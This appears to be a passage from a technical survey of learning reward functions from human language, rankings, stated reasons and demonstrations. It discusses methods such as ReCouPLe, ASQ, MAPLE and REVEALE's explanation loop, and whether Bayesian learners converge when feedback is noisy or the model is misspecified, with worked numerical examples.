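In the car example, suppose each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and σ² = ½, as in Sumers and colleagues' settings. The car fails to stop for a pedestrian with dogs, and the passenger's complaint gets a ζ of −10. The complaint concerns both features, so f = (½, ½). Both means move to −9.6 and both variances fall to 13, but the variance of the difference between the two weights stays at 50. Criticism of a scene that contains both features therefore leaves the same ambiguity as a ranking does.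 If the passenger adds that failing to stop for a dog is bad, again with a ζ of −10, f is (0, 1) and the variance of the dog weight falls to 0.5. The variance of the pedestrian weight also falls, from 13 to 2.3, because the program already had a good estimate of the sum of the two weights.

Human teachers used evaluative feedback in 63 percent of rounds, descriptive in 34 percent and imperative in 6 percent. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. Another 148 people then taught the programs live. The simple program scored 34.7 percent of the maximum, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations scored 35.0 percent. A "pragmatic" version of the simple program scored 42.8 percent, close to the 44.3 percent scored by human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

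The pragmatic version makes two further assumptions about how people talk. It counts a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and after every message it lowers the weights of all features the teacher did not mention. Given one kind of message at a time, it scored 58.2 on descriptions, 50.4 on evaluations and 31.7 on imperatives. Lowering the weights of unmentioned features makes sense when the teacher can see every object on the board, but a teacher who can't foresee everything that might turn up may leave out a feature simply because they didn't think of it.

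### Instructions and descriptions

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) divide advice into instructions, which give information about the desired policy, and descriptions, which give information about the reward. In their example, a guide advises mushroom pickers. If the guide gives the instruction "Take the spotted red one", a listener who takes it literally can follow it in any patch that contains such a mushroom but has to pick at random everywhere else. "Blue is worth −2" is a description that rules out all weights giving blue another value, and it is useful in every patch with a blue mushroom.

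Which one a helpful guide should use depends on how long the picker will be alone. Suppose the picker will visit H patches, and the guide can see only the first. The value of an utterance u is then

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Bigr)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where the two terms are the reward that the picker can expect in the visible patch and in an average unknown one. At H = 1 only the visible patch counts, and at H = 4 the unknown patches have three quarters of the weight. In simulations with nine kinds of mushroom, instructions gave the best possible result at H = 1 and descriptions did better over longer horizons. In one example, a guide planning far ahead described the colour green, which made no difference in the patch at hand but mattered most elsewhere.

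Descriptions therefore suit a reward that the system will reuse in new situations. They can also cover things that are absent, such as the rare or hazardous cases that Sumers and colleagues mention, like poisonous mushrooms. A lone dog is a similar case. The driver already stops in the recordings, so "Stop here" adds little to them, but a statement about dogs adds information they lack.

An instruction still contains some information about the reward, because a guide would give it under some weights and not under others. The learner can extract this information with Bayes' rule. It usually doesn't know what horizon the guide had in mind, so it averages over the possibilities:

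$$P(w \mid u, s) \propto P(w) \sum_{H} P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)$$

Guides with a short horizon favour instructions, so an instruction is a sign that the guide was thinking mainly of the present patch s. The learner should therefore generalise from it cautiously. But simply assuming a horizon is risky. In simulations for a shorter companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found that a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker's did worse than one who took the words literally.

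To test the theory on people, the researchers asked 99 participants to each advise 28 imaginary tourists by choosing advice from menus. All but three participants used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions otherwise. Given a single piece of advice, a literal listener earned an average of 0.79 in new patches, while a listener who inferred the horizon earned 0.94. Perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. Most of the improvement came from instructions, which help little in new patches when taken literally.

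### Reasons attached to rankings

People can also give a reason for a ranking. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, imagine training a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison has a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these data perfectly using only colour, and will then rank a small red box above a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the reason identifies size as the feature that matters.

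Their method, ReCouPLe, represents both words and behaviour as vectors. A language encoder that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. A second encoder, which the system does train, turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is φ(τ)·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part along the reason and a residual at right angles to it:

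$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau)$$

The reward splits in the same way into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. One part of the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for rankings, computed from r∥ alone so that the part of the reward along the reason has to account for the preference. A second part penalises differences in the residual, r⊥. The strict version of this penalty, (r⊥(τ_A) − r⊥(τ_B))², pushes the two residuals to be equal. A looser version only requires r∥ to differ more between τ_A and τ_B than r⊥ does. A third part keeps r∥ from making up the whole reward.

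Suppose vectors have two entries, "larger" corresponds to ψ = (1, 0), and θ = (1, 1). An encoder that uses only the second entry might map picking up the large red box to (0, 1) and picking up the small blue one to (0, 0). The rewards are 1 and 0, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73. But r∥ is 0 for both, so the probability based on r∥ is only 0.5, and the strict penalty is 1. An encoder that maps the two actions to (1, 0) and (0, 0) fits the ranking equally well, but its probability based on r∥ is also 0.73, and it has no penalty.

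However, these losses don't force the first entry to represent size. The encoder learns from scratch what to put there, and if large boxes are always red, it could put redness there and satisfy every part of the loss. In the experiments, a second task with the colours reversed counts against this shortcut. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when it has to place it in a bin, but the reason is the same both times ("the cube is larger"). Redness along the shared direction would then give the wrong answer in one of the tasks. The reason helps by linking the two tasks, and it might not have helped at all in the red-box example on its own.

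Hwang and colleagues tested the learned rewards after swapping the colours, and also on a task that the system had never seen. The new task was picking up and placing a puck, after training on pushing it, pushing it past a wall, and picking and placing it past a wall. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each reward ranked correctly, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped | New task |
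|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.547 |
| Reasons as an additional score | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.553 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.663 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.627 |

With the original colours, all four methods ranked at least 94 percent of the picking and placing pairs correctly, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. When the system worked from camera images, the strict version raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 0.167 to 0.707. But with four training tasks and no images, the strict version did slightly worse than rankings alone on one of the tasks (0.860 against 0.907). On the new task it still misranked a third of the pairs. A reason for every pair seems unnecessary, since accuracy on picking was 0.783 when only a quarter of the pairs came with one.

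ReCouPLe trains a single reward model with a loss instead of computing a posterior, so it doesn't measure how many other reward models fit. It also doesn't model the chance that a reason is mistaken, so a mistaken reason shapes the model as much as a correct one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains one reward model on rankings and reason labels together, then adds the learned reward to a robot's task reward to balance efficiency against things like safety and smoothness.

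A Bayesian version would need the probability that a person gives a certain reason, and Hwang and colleagues have a formula for this, which they use to generate artificial reasons for the puck tasks:

$$P(\text{reason } j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k}}$$

Δ_j is the amount that feature j contributes to the preferred trajectory's lead. Suppose one candidate reward gives a point for picking up a large box, another gives a point for picking up a red one, and the rankings fit both equally well. A person would give size as the reason with probability 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second. If the odds start even, one person citing size moves them to 2.7:1 in favour of the first candidate, and three doing so independently move them to 20:1. Unlike ReCouPLe's encoder, this learner has to be able to recognise size from the start.

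### Asking for new demonstrations

Reasons are also useful for a different problem, which is that people overlook things. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at all sorts of distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have had enough to do with the cup. In their model, each feature has its own level of attention β_i as well as a weight θ_i:

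$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

Here φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory. Only the product β_iθ_i affects the probability. A weight of zero with full attention and a weight of one with no attention both make the product zero, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

Their method, ASQ (ambiguity-sensitive querying), starts by looking for features that the person may have overlooked. A person who is watching the distance to the laptop will keep it roughly constant, so a large variance across demonstrations suggests that the person wasn't watching it. To decide what counts as large, the program simulates demonstrators who optimise each feature and others who ignore it. It then computes which set of neglected features best explains the observed variances. A feature that nobody cares about, such as the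 distance to a fork, will also vary a lot. At this stage, ASQ can distinguish such features from overlooked ones only by common-sense knowledge, so it first has a large language model remove features that a typical person would consider unnecessary.

The robot then names the doubtful features, for example "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. In response, people watch the laptop and may let the cup tilt. A learner that assumed constant attention would take the tilting to mean that people care less about spills. Suppose that both features have equal weight, but ten early demonstrations reflect only the cup and five new ones reflect only the laptop. If the preferences are weak enough for their effects to add up, pooling all fifteen would give the laptop about half the weight of the cup.

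ASQ avoids this by using two likelihoods with the same θ. For the early demonstrations, it sets attention low on the doubtful features and high on the rest, and it does the reverse for the new demonstrations. As with verdicts on explanations, the learner has to account for what it asked.

In simulation, each demonstrator ignored one or two of four features in ten early demonstrations and then gave up to five more. ASQ learned better rewards than programs that asked about random features, and did almost as well as one that was told which features the demonstrator had ignored. The exception was the cup's height above the table. Demonstrators who ignored height had little to correct, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

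Merker and colleagues then had twelve people teach a real robot arm, and compared three ways for the robot to request demonstrations. It either asked without comment, first acted out what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the request, not the robot's ability to detect that feature. The quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked without comment and by 0.016 when it acted out what it had learned.

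Most of this gain depended on the attention weights. Without them, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the same weights to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature helped mainly because it gave the learner a reason to assume what people were attending to. People who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

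The request was also ambiguous. Some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a cue to demonstrate a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. In the task where the uncertain feature was the distance to a person, the spread between participants more than tripled. A learner that pooled several people's demonstrations could mistake this spread for inattention, even though everyone was paying attention.

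Participants also disagreed on which request they liked. Five preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot's plan, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked the plan said it gave them something concrete to fix, and those who liked the named feature were glad to have one thing to focus on. Participants' ratings of mental and physical workload did not differ significantly between conditions.

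### Words and rankings in one posterior

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) shares two authors with REVEALE and extends that paper's formula to ordinary language. It replaces the factor for verdicts, P(C|R), with P(L|w), where L is everything a person has said about their preferences and w contains a weight for each of several concepts, such as speed, safety and scenery.

The rankings still enter through the Bradley-Terry model. There is no comparable formula for P(L|w), the probability that somebody with given weights would say "I'm planning a weekend drive to enjoy the countryside". By Bayes' rule, however, P(L|w) times the prior P(w) is proportional to P(w|L), the probability of the weights given the words. So MAPLE gives the words to a large language model and asks it for weights. It collects several answers w₁, …, w_n and favours weights that are close to them:

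$$P(w \mid L) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\beta_l}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(w_i, w)\Bigr)$$

In the driving example, suppose a passenger says that dogs matter about as much as pedestrians, and the language model returns the weight pairs (−0.5, −0.5), (−0.6, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.6). With Euclidean distance and β_l = 5, weights of −0.5 for both become 21 times as probable as weights of −1 for the pedestrian and 0 for the dog.

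The substitution is correct algebra, but the language model's answer also reflects assumptions about what people usually want. If the passenger doesn't mention safety, the model will fill in a typical value. The words and the rankings also may not be independent evidence, because a comment that explains a ranking partly repeats it.

MAPLE's experiments used simulated people in two settings, a route planner based on real road maps and a small household world. After five rounds of feedback in the household world, rankings alone predicted 82 percent of new preferences correctly. Adding words raised this to 92 percent with Mistral-7B, a small open model. With GPT-4o-mini the figure was 83 percent, but the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour by 3.90, compared with 1.40 for rankings alone, because the model had inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. As in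 DogWalk, ranking accuracy did not reveal a mistake that mattered once the system acted on its reward.

The words almost entirely determined the relative sizes of the weights, which barely changed as rankings accumulated. With rankings alone, the relative sizes were still far off in the household world after 30 rounds. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that rankings are better for calibrating the overall size of the weights. The language term may also have outweighed the rankings, in which case rankings would be slow to correct an instruction that the language model had misread.

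### Are the stated reasons accurate?

The simulated people in these experiments give accurate reasons because a program derives those reasons from the true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons and that real ones may be noisy. Real people's reasons may not match their reward because they choose to say something else or are wrong about themselves.

Even a helpful person can have a motive to say something untrue. Suppose one of three mushrooms has spots, and spots are worth +1. In the simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a tourist who hears the true value from a guide, and knows nothing else about the mushrooms, picks the spotted one 91 percent of the time. If the guide claims +2, this rises to 99.5 percent. The exaggeration helps with this choice but does harm later, when the tourist has to weigh spots against something else. Simulated guides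 with a short horizon often exaggerated like this. Human participants regularly chose the true description, even though a false one would have earned the tourist more. If people are generally this truthful, a learner can take their numbers more literally than if they cared only about the result.

But these participants had learned the value of each feature from the game. In the earlier experiment the teachers also saw the values on screen, and Merker and colleagues told their participants about all four objectives beforehand. The experiments therefore show how people communicate a reward they were given, not how well they can identify what they themselves want. A person might pick the red box because its colour caught their eye, yet believe they chose it for its size. As long as the large box is always red, no ranking will reveal the mistake.

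People's stated reasons can be much weaker evidence than they appear when people are mistaken about them. Suppose passengers cite safety as their reason for preferring a route in 90 percent of the cases where safety decided the matter and in 10 percent of the cases where speed did. Each such statement then favours safety over speed by 9:1. If they instead cite safety in 80 percent of the cases where speed decided, because safety sounds more respectable, the ratio is only 1.125:1. Ten independent statements of this kind would favour safety by about 3:1, but a learner that assumed a ratio of 9:1 would calculate odds of more than three billion to one.

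Reasons can also be true but incomplete. If size contributes 2 to a preference and speed contributes 1, then under the formula for artificial reasons, people cite size 73 percent of the time and speed otherwise. When they cite size, ReCouPLe's strict version would penalise any difference in speed between the two trajectories, although speed also mattered. This may be why the looser version did better in a test where people could have several reasons and the background colour was misleading. It ranked 79 and 90 percent of pairs correctly on two pushing tasks after the colours were swapped, compared with 71 and 76 percent for the strict version.

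A designer can check a reason by testing a choice that it predicts. Someone who says they chose a box for its size should prefer a large blue box to a small red one. If they choose the red box, either the reason was wrong or the choice was a mistake, or perhaps they had no settled preference until someone asked. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the designer cannot tell which from behaviour alone, so the designer has to decide in advance how much to trust what people say compared with what they choose.

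## Does repeated explanation and feedback converge or stall?

ILV keeps testing and updating until the MAP reward passes every test. Whether this process converges depends on what we want from it. We may want the loop to end, or the posterior to concentrate (so that nearly all the probability is on one reward function), or the posterior to concentrate on the intended reward. ILV can achieve some of these and not others:

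| Situation | Does the loop end? | Does the posterior concentrate? | On the intended reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidates, critic never errs | yes | yes | yes |
| Critic approves a correct saliency map | yes | no, signs can remain open | – |
| Critic approves scores that are roughly right | yes | yes | no |
| Intended reward is not a candidate, critic accepts only exact scores | no | yes | no |
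| Weights can take any value, critic accepts only exact scores | no | yes | yes |

### What Proposition 1 establishes

Mahmud and colleagues prove one result about the loop as a whole, their Proposition 1. It refers to two sets of reward functions. Δ(D) contains those that give the higher-ranked trajectory in every recorded pair the larger total. Δ(X) contains those whose explanations the critic would approve at every test state. According to the proposition, as β approaches infinity,

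$$P(R \mid D, C) = 0 \quad \text{for every } R \notin \Delta(D) \cap \Delta(X)$$

Mahmud and colleagues argue that a reward function outside either set has a likelihood of zero. They conclude that ILV always produces a correct solution, meaning one that belongs to both sets. They call a solution optimal if it is the member of both sets closest to what the human wants.

The argument has a gap because the hard likelihood rules out only rewards that violate a constraint in C, and C may not contain enough constraints to rule out every reward the critic would reject. In the earlier example with four candidate weights, w₄ met the only constraint after the first ranking and had a probability of ⅓, although the critic would have rejected its explanation. The proposition doesn't show that ILV will stop, but it does hold once ILV has stopped, because C then contains an approved explanation for every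 test state and any remaining candidate has to reproduce all of them.

The proposition also doesn't limit the number of rounds or show that the two sets overlap. If one recorded ranking is wrong, there may be no reward function that satisfies every constraint, in which case the posterior is undefined. If the sets do overlap, they may share many reward functions. For example, two neural networks can have the same gradients at every test state but different gradients on an empty road that no test covers.

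The experiments don't fill these gaps, because Mahmud and colleagues gave ILV a fixed number of rankings in their main comparisons. In their 2024 restatement, they leave formal guarantees for critics of varying accuracy to future work.

### When the loop must succeed

We can prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. Suppose there are N candidates, the intended reward is one of them, no two have the same explanations, and every verdict is correct. ILV shows the explanations of two remaining candidates, A and B, and the critic prefers A's. A critic who wanted B would have preferred B's explanation because it would have matched their own exactly, so we can rule out B. Every comparison removes at least the losing candidate, and correct verdicts never remove the intended reward, so finding it takes at most N − 1 comparisons.

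With four candidates, that means at most three comparisons. A thousand candidates could take 999, but ten would be enough if each comparison split the remaining candidates evenly.

Some comparisons may end in a tie. The weights w₁ and w₄ are both 0.71 away from w₃, so a critic who wants w₃ has no reason to prefer either. ILV then draws another alternative. Ties can delay the process but can't block it, because a pair that includes the intended reward is never tied.

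### Stalls with an accurate critic

The papers on REVEALE don't discuss how the loop might fail, but several failures follow from its equations.

A MAP reward can remain the most probable after the critic rejects it, because a rejection adds no constraint by itself. If the critic likes the alternative even less, the remaining candidates keep their relative odds, so the same reward function is still the most probable in the next round, and the critic rejects it again. Suppose the recordings had left w₂ with a probability of 0.60, w₁ and w₄ with 0.19 each, and the intended w₃ with 0.02. ILV explains w₂, and the chance that it draws w₃ as the alternative is only 0.02/0.40, or 5 percent. Otherwise it draws w₁ or w₄, which the critic likes less than w₂, and ILV explains w₂ again in the next round.

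With a short list of candidates, this delay lasts only a few rounds. It becomes permanent if the intended reward is missing from the list. Without w₃, for example, the critic prefers w₂ to w₁ and then w₂ to w₄, which leaves w₂ with a probability of 1. The critic still rejects w₂, and ILV has no alternative left to propose.

Eliminating every reward with exactly the rejected explanation would fix the first problem, because the MAP reward would then change after each rejection. If the intended reward were missing from the list, the list would eventually be empty, and the designer would at least know that something was wrong with it.

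Continuous weights cause a different stall. Any number of correct rankings still leaves a region of possible weights around the intended ones, so the MAP reward has zero chance of matching them exactly, and a critic who accepts only an exact match will never approve. Three rankings in the earlier example narrowed the dog weight to between −0.375 and −0.625. If the critic accepts anything within 0.05 of −0.5, a weight picked at random from that range passes with probability 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.001, the range has to halve about seven more times before a pass becomes likely.

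Real critics have some tolerance, so the loop will usually end. But storing the approved scores as exact can then rule out the intended reward, as in the earlier case of a critic who approved w₂. A safer rule would keep every reward whose explanation is close enough to the approved one:

$$d\bigl(X_{\text{approved}}(s),\,X_R(s)\bigr) \le \varepsilon$$

The intended reward stays in as long as ε is at least as large as the critic's tolerance.

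### What mistakes do

Exact storage is even riskier if the critic sometimes approves by mistake. A linear reward has the same gradient at every state, so one approval permanently fixes the weights. Suppose ILV tests a wrong MAP reward at 20 states and the critic has an independent 5 percent chance of approving it at each. The critic will almost certainly withhold approval at one or more of them, so the loop continues. But the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and it rises with the number of states tested. One approval is enough to give the intended reward a probability of zero. If an alternative beats the MAP reward at any other state, that verdict contradicts the approval and no candidate remains. Otherwise, the wrong reward is the only one left.

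Rankings can also contradict each other. Suppose a critic prefers explanation a to b, b to c, and c to a. With a linear reward and cosine similarity, the weights w would have to satisfy

$$w\cdot(\hat a-\hat b)>0, \qquad w\cdot(\hat b-\hat c)>0, \qquad w\cdot(\hat c-\hat a)>0$$

The three left-hand sides add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and no weights satisfy the constraints. This can be hard to detect from a sample of weights. If each ranking removes half the sample, 17 rankings leave fewer than one of 100,000 weights on average. An empty sample could therefore mean that the critic was inconsistent, or that the region of possible weights has become too small for the sample to hit. Running the random walk again after each round makes the second possibility less likely.

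Under the hard likelihood, a single wrong ranking eliminates the intended reward, even if it contradicts no other ranking. If the critic makes independent errors 5 percent of the time, the probability that the intended reward remains after 64 comparisons is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04. Raising that probability to 95 percent would require an error rate of at most about one in 1,250 comparisons.

The soft likelihood lets correct verdicts outweigh mistakes. Take the intended reward and one rival that predicts the opposite verdict, and let e be the critic's error rate. A correct verdict multiplies the odds in favour of the intended reward by (1 − e)/e, and a wrong one divides them by the same amount. On average, the logarithm of the odds therefore grows per comparison by

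$$(1-e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e} \;-\; e\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e} \;=\; (1-2e)\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The last column of this table shows how many comparisons it takes to get from even odds to 1,000:1 at that average rate:

| Error rate | Hard: chance of surviving 64 comparisons | Soft: average gain in log-odds | Soft: comparisons to reach 1,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 4.50 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 2.65 | 3 |
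| 20% | less than 1 in a million | 0.83 | 9 |
| 40% | practically zero | 0.08 | 86 |
| 50% | practically zero | 0 | never |

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the corresponding result for two possible states of the world and noisy signals. If the signals are independent and right more than half the time, the belief in the true state almost surely converges to certainty.

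In this two-candidate case, the learner doesn't need to know the exact error rate. If it assumes 5 percent and the true rate is 20 percent, the log-odds grow by 0.6 × ln 19, or 1.77, per comparison, about twice as fast as they should. The learner becomes overconfident but still moves in the right direction. If the critic is wrong more than half the time, the same formula gives a negative number, and more feedback makes the learner more certain of the rival. This can happen even with a critic who is usually right. For example, a critic who judges 95 percent of all explanations correctly, but misreads the sign on the dog score and gets 60 percent of the dog comparisons wrong, will move the posterior towards the wrong dog weight.

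### Explanations too similar to compare

As the posterior narrows, the MAP reward and the alternatives become more similar. For example, two rewards might give a pedestrian and a dog weights of (−0.71, −0.29) and (−0.69, −0.31). With the confidence parameter α at 6.2, the value that matched a 90 percent critic earlier, a critic who wants one of these rewards will prefer its explanation only 54 percent of the time. Reaching odds of 99:1 would take about 300 comparisons. Halving the distance between the explanations would roughly quadruple that number.

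When the critic can't choose, ILV draws more alternatives, but they come from the same narrow posterior. Searching for a better pair to show doesn't help much either. If two candidates' explanations are a distance D apart, their distances to any third explanation differ by at most D. Under the soft likelihood, one ranking can therefore change the odds between the two candidates by a factor of at most e^(2αD), whichever explanations the critic sees. In this example that factor is about 1.4.

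Similar weights usually lead to similar behaviour, so the remaining difference often doesn't matter. But small errors can add up. In the corridor example, a bonus of 0.2 for standing next to the goal kept the robot from entering it. At a discount of 0.99, a bonus of only 0.02 has the same effect, and a critic comparing scores could easily miss it. The same critic would easily rank a robot that reaches the goal above one that stands next to it. So when the explanations become too similar, the system can compute a policy for each remaining candidate and ask the critic to rank the resulting behaviour.

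### Choosing what to ask

ILV compares the MAP reward with a random draw from the posterior. Other methods search for the most useful question, but a poor definition of "useful" can make them stall. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found such a problem in volume removal, a popular criterion for choosing which trajectories a person should compare. It favours the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the candidates. For two options A and B, this means maximising

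$$V = 1 - \bar P(A)^2 - \bar P(B)^2$$

where P̄(A) is the learner's overall probability that the person will choose A, averaged over all candidates. V is largest when both probabilities are ½. A good question can achieve this, if half the candidates predict A and the other half predict B. But so can two identical options, since everyone chooses between them at random. The criterion rates both questions equally highly, although the answer to the second contains no information.

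In practice, programs that use volume removal usually don't show people identical options, because they fail to find the true maximum and choose another question instead. But their questions still tend to be hard to answer. In an example by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second, and asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Half the possible speeds are on each side, but the user can't tell the two apart.

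Bıyık and colleagues recommend maximising information gain instead:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\bigr]$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. A question with two identical options scores 1 − 1 = 0. A question that splits the candidate rewards evenly scores 1 − 0 = 1 if the person always answers correctly, and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 if the person is right 90 percent of the time.

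In four simulated environments, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that resulted. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage over volume removal, with fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

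Another improvement is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues give this answer its own probability, which is highest when the two options are equally good. If we apply their formula to explanations, a tie becomes evidence about what the critic wants. Suppose the four candidates from the worked example each have a probability of ¼, and the critic says that w₁ and w₄ are about equally good. With α = 6.2 and Bıyık and colleagues' setting for the smallest difference people notice, a critic who wants w₃ would say this 46 percent of the time, one who wants w₂ 3 percent of the time, and one who wants w₁ or w₄ almost never. The probability of w₃ therefore rises to 0.94. Under ILV, the same response would not change the probabilities.

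A learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's expected gain and stop when even the best question's gain is less than its cost. They prove that this rule is optimal for a learner that values information minus cost, because the expected benefit of further questions can't grow later. Suppose a question costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits, and two candidates are equally probable. With α = 6.2, comparing explanations that are 0.35 apart has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, so the question is worth asking. If the best available comparison is between explanations only 0.1 apart, the expected gain is 0.07 bits, and the learner should stop. This rule would end the loop even if the critic never approves. But stopping only shows that more questions of this kind aren't worth their cost, so the MAP reward still needs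 a separate check.

Mahmud and colleagues mention active learning, in which a program chooses its own questions, as future work for REVEALE. Bıyık and colleagues point out that choosing questions by information gain requires an accurate model of how people answer. If the model is wrong about which explanations people find easy to compare, it will also be wrong about which questions are easy.

### Does enough feedback guarantee the right answer?

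The soft-likelihood calculation above involved only two candidates. The classic general result is a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution and that the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values produce different data distributions. If the true value is drawn from the prior, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates around it as observations accumulate.

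REVEALE doesn't always meet these assumptions. Saliency maps can't identify a reward unless the ranked trajectories determine the signs. Two rewards are also indistinguishable if their explanations are identical at the test states. ILV's questions depend on earlier answers, so the verdicts are not independent draws from one distribution.

Part of the proof still works for such questions. A Bayesian learner with a correct model can't expect its probability for a candidate to rise or fall on average; if it could, it should already have changed that probability. Sequences with this property are called martingales, and Miller uses a theorem about them which implies that the probability converges, though not necessarily to 0 or 1. If later questions stop distinguishing two candidates, their probabilities can stay at 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

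The theorem also allows exceptions, because it guarantees success only for a set of true values to which the prior gives a total probability of 1. A learner that starts out certain of one reward function will stay certain of it, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the prior gave every other reward function a probability of zero. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls it a major drawback that the theorem doesn't identify which values belong to the set. The exceptions are harmless when there is a finite list of candidates, each with a positive prior probability. For a list of weights with a positive prior density everywhere, Miller notes that the exceptions have zero volume. If the unknown is infinite-dimensional, such as an arbitrary function, the guarantee can fail for a very large set of values even when the prior looks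 sensible.

Agreement between learners is not a reliable sign of success. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* presents a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins about two people with different priors who agree on what is impossible. After enough shared data, they will make nearly the same predictions about future data. Two learners that see only saliency maps would therefore come to agree on what the critic will say next, but they could still disagree about whether the car should avoid dogs or aim for them.

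### When no candidate is right

In practice, the person may care about something that none of the features measures, so the intended reward isn't on the list. The likelihood may also misdescribe how critics judge. Statisticians call a model with either problem misspecified. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) explains that the posterior then can't approach the truth, because it can only put probability on what is in the model.

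Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions all the posterior probability ends up on a limited set of candidates. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but can contain more than one candidate if it is not. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed distribution over the set.

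The candidates in this set are usually those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the average amount by which the true distribution gives the data a higher log-probability than the candidate does. If a critic prefers one explanation with probability p and a candidate predicts q, the divergence is

$$K = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that the posterior may fail to concentrate on the closest candidate without further assumptions. Most of their results are for identically distributed data, and they describe their extension to other data as preliminary. Verdicts on different questions are not identically distributed.

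Which candidate is closest depends on the questions. Suppose a person wants the car to stop for dogs and cyclists. Candidate A rewards stopping only for dogs, and candidate B only for cyclists. The critic answers questions of both kinds correctly 90 percent of the time. Candidate A gives the right probabilities for the dog answers but makes the cyclist answers fifty-fifty, so it has a divergence of 0.37 on each cyclist question. B has the same divergence on each dog question. If 70 percent of the questions are about dogs, the log-odds shift towards A by an average of 0.15 per verdict. After 64 verdicts, A is ahead by about 12,000:1, and the learner is practically certain of a reward function under which the car won't stop for cyclists.

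If the two kinds of question are equally common, neither candidate has an advantage on average, but the log-odds still move up and down at random. After 64 verdicts they are typically about 6 away from zero, and in about a third of cases one candidate leads by more than 400:1 by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with two distributions that are equally far from the truth, where a naive Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one is better. It also cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford on classification with an infinite-dimensional model, in which the posterior forever puts most of its probability on a bad candidate, though which one keeps changing.

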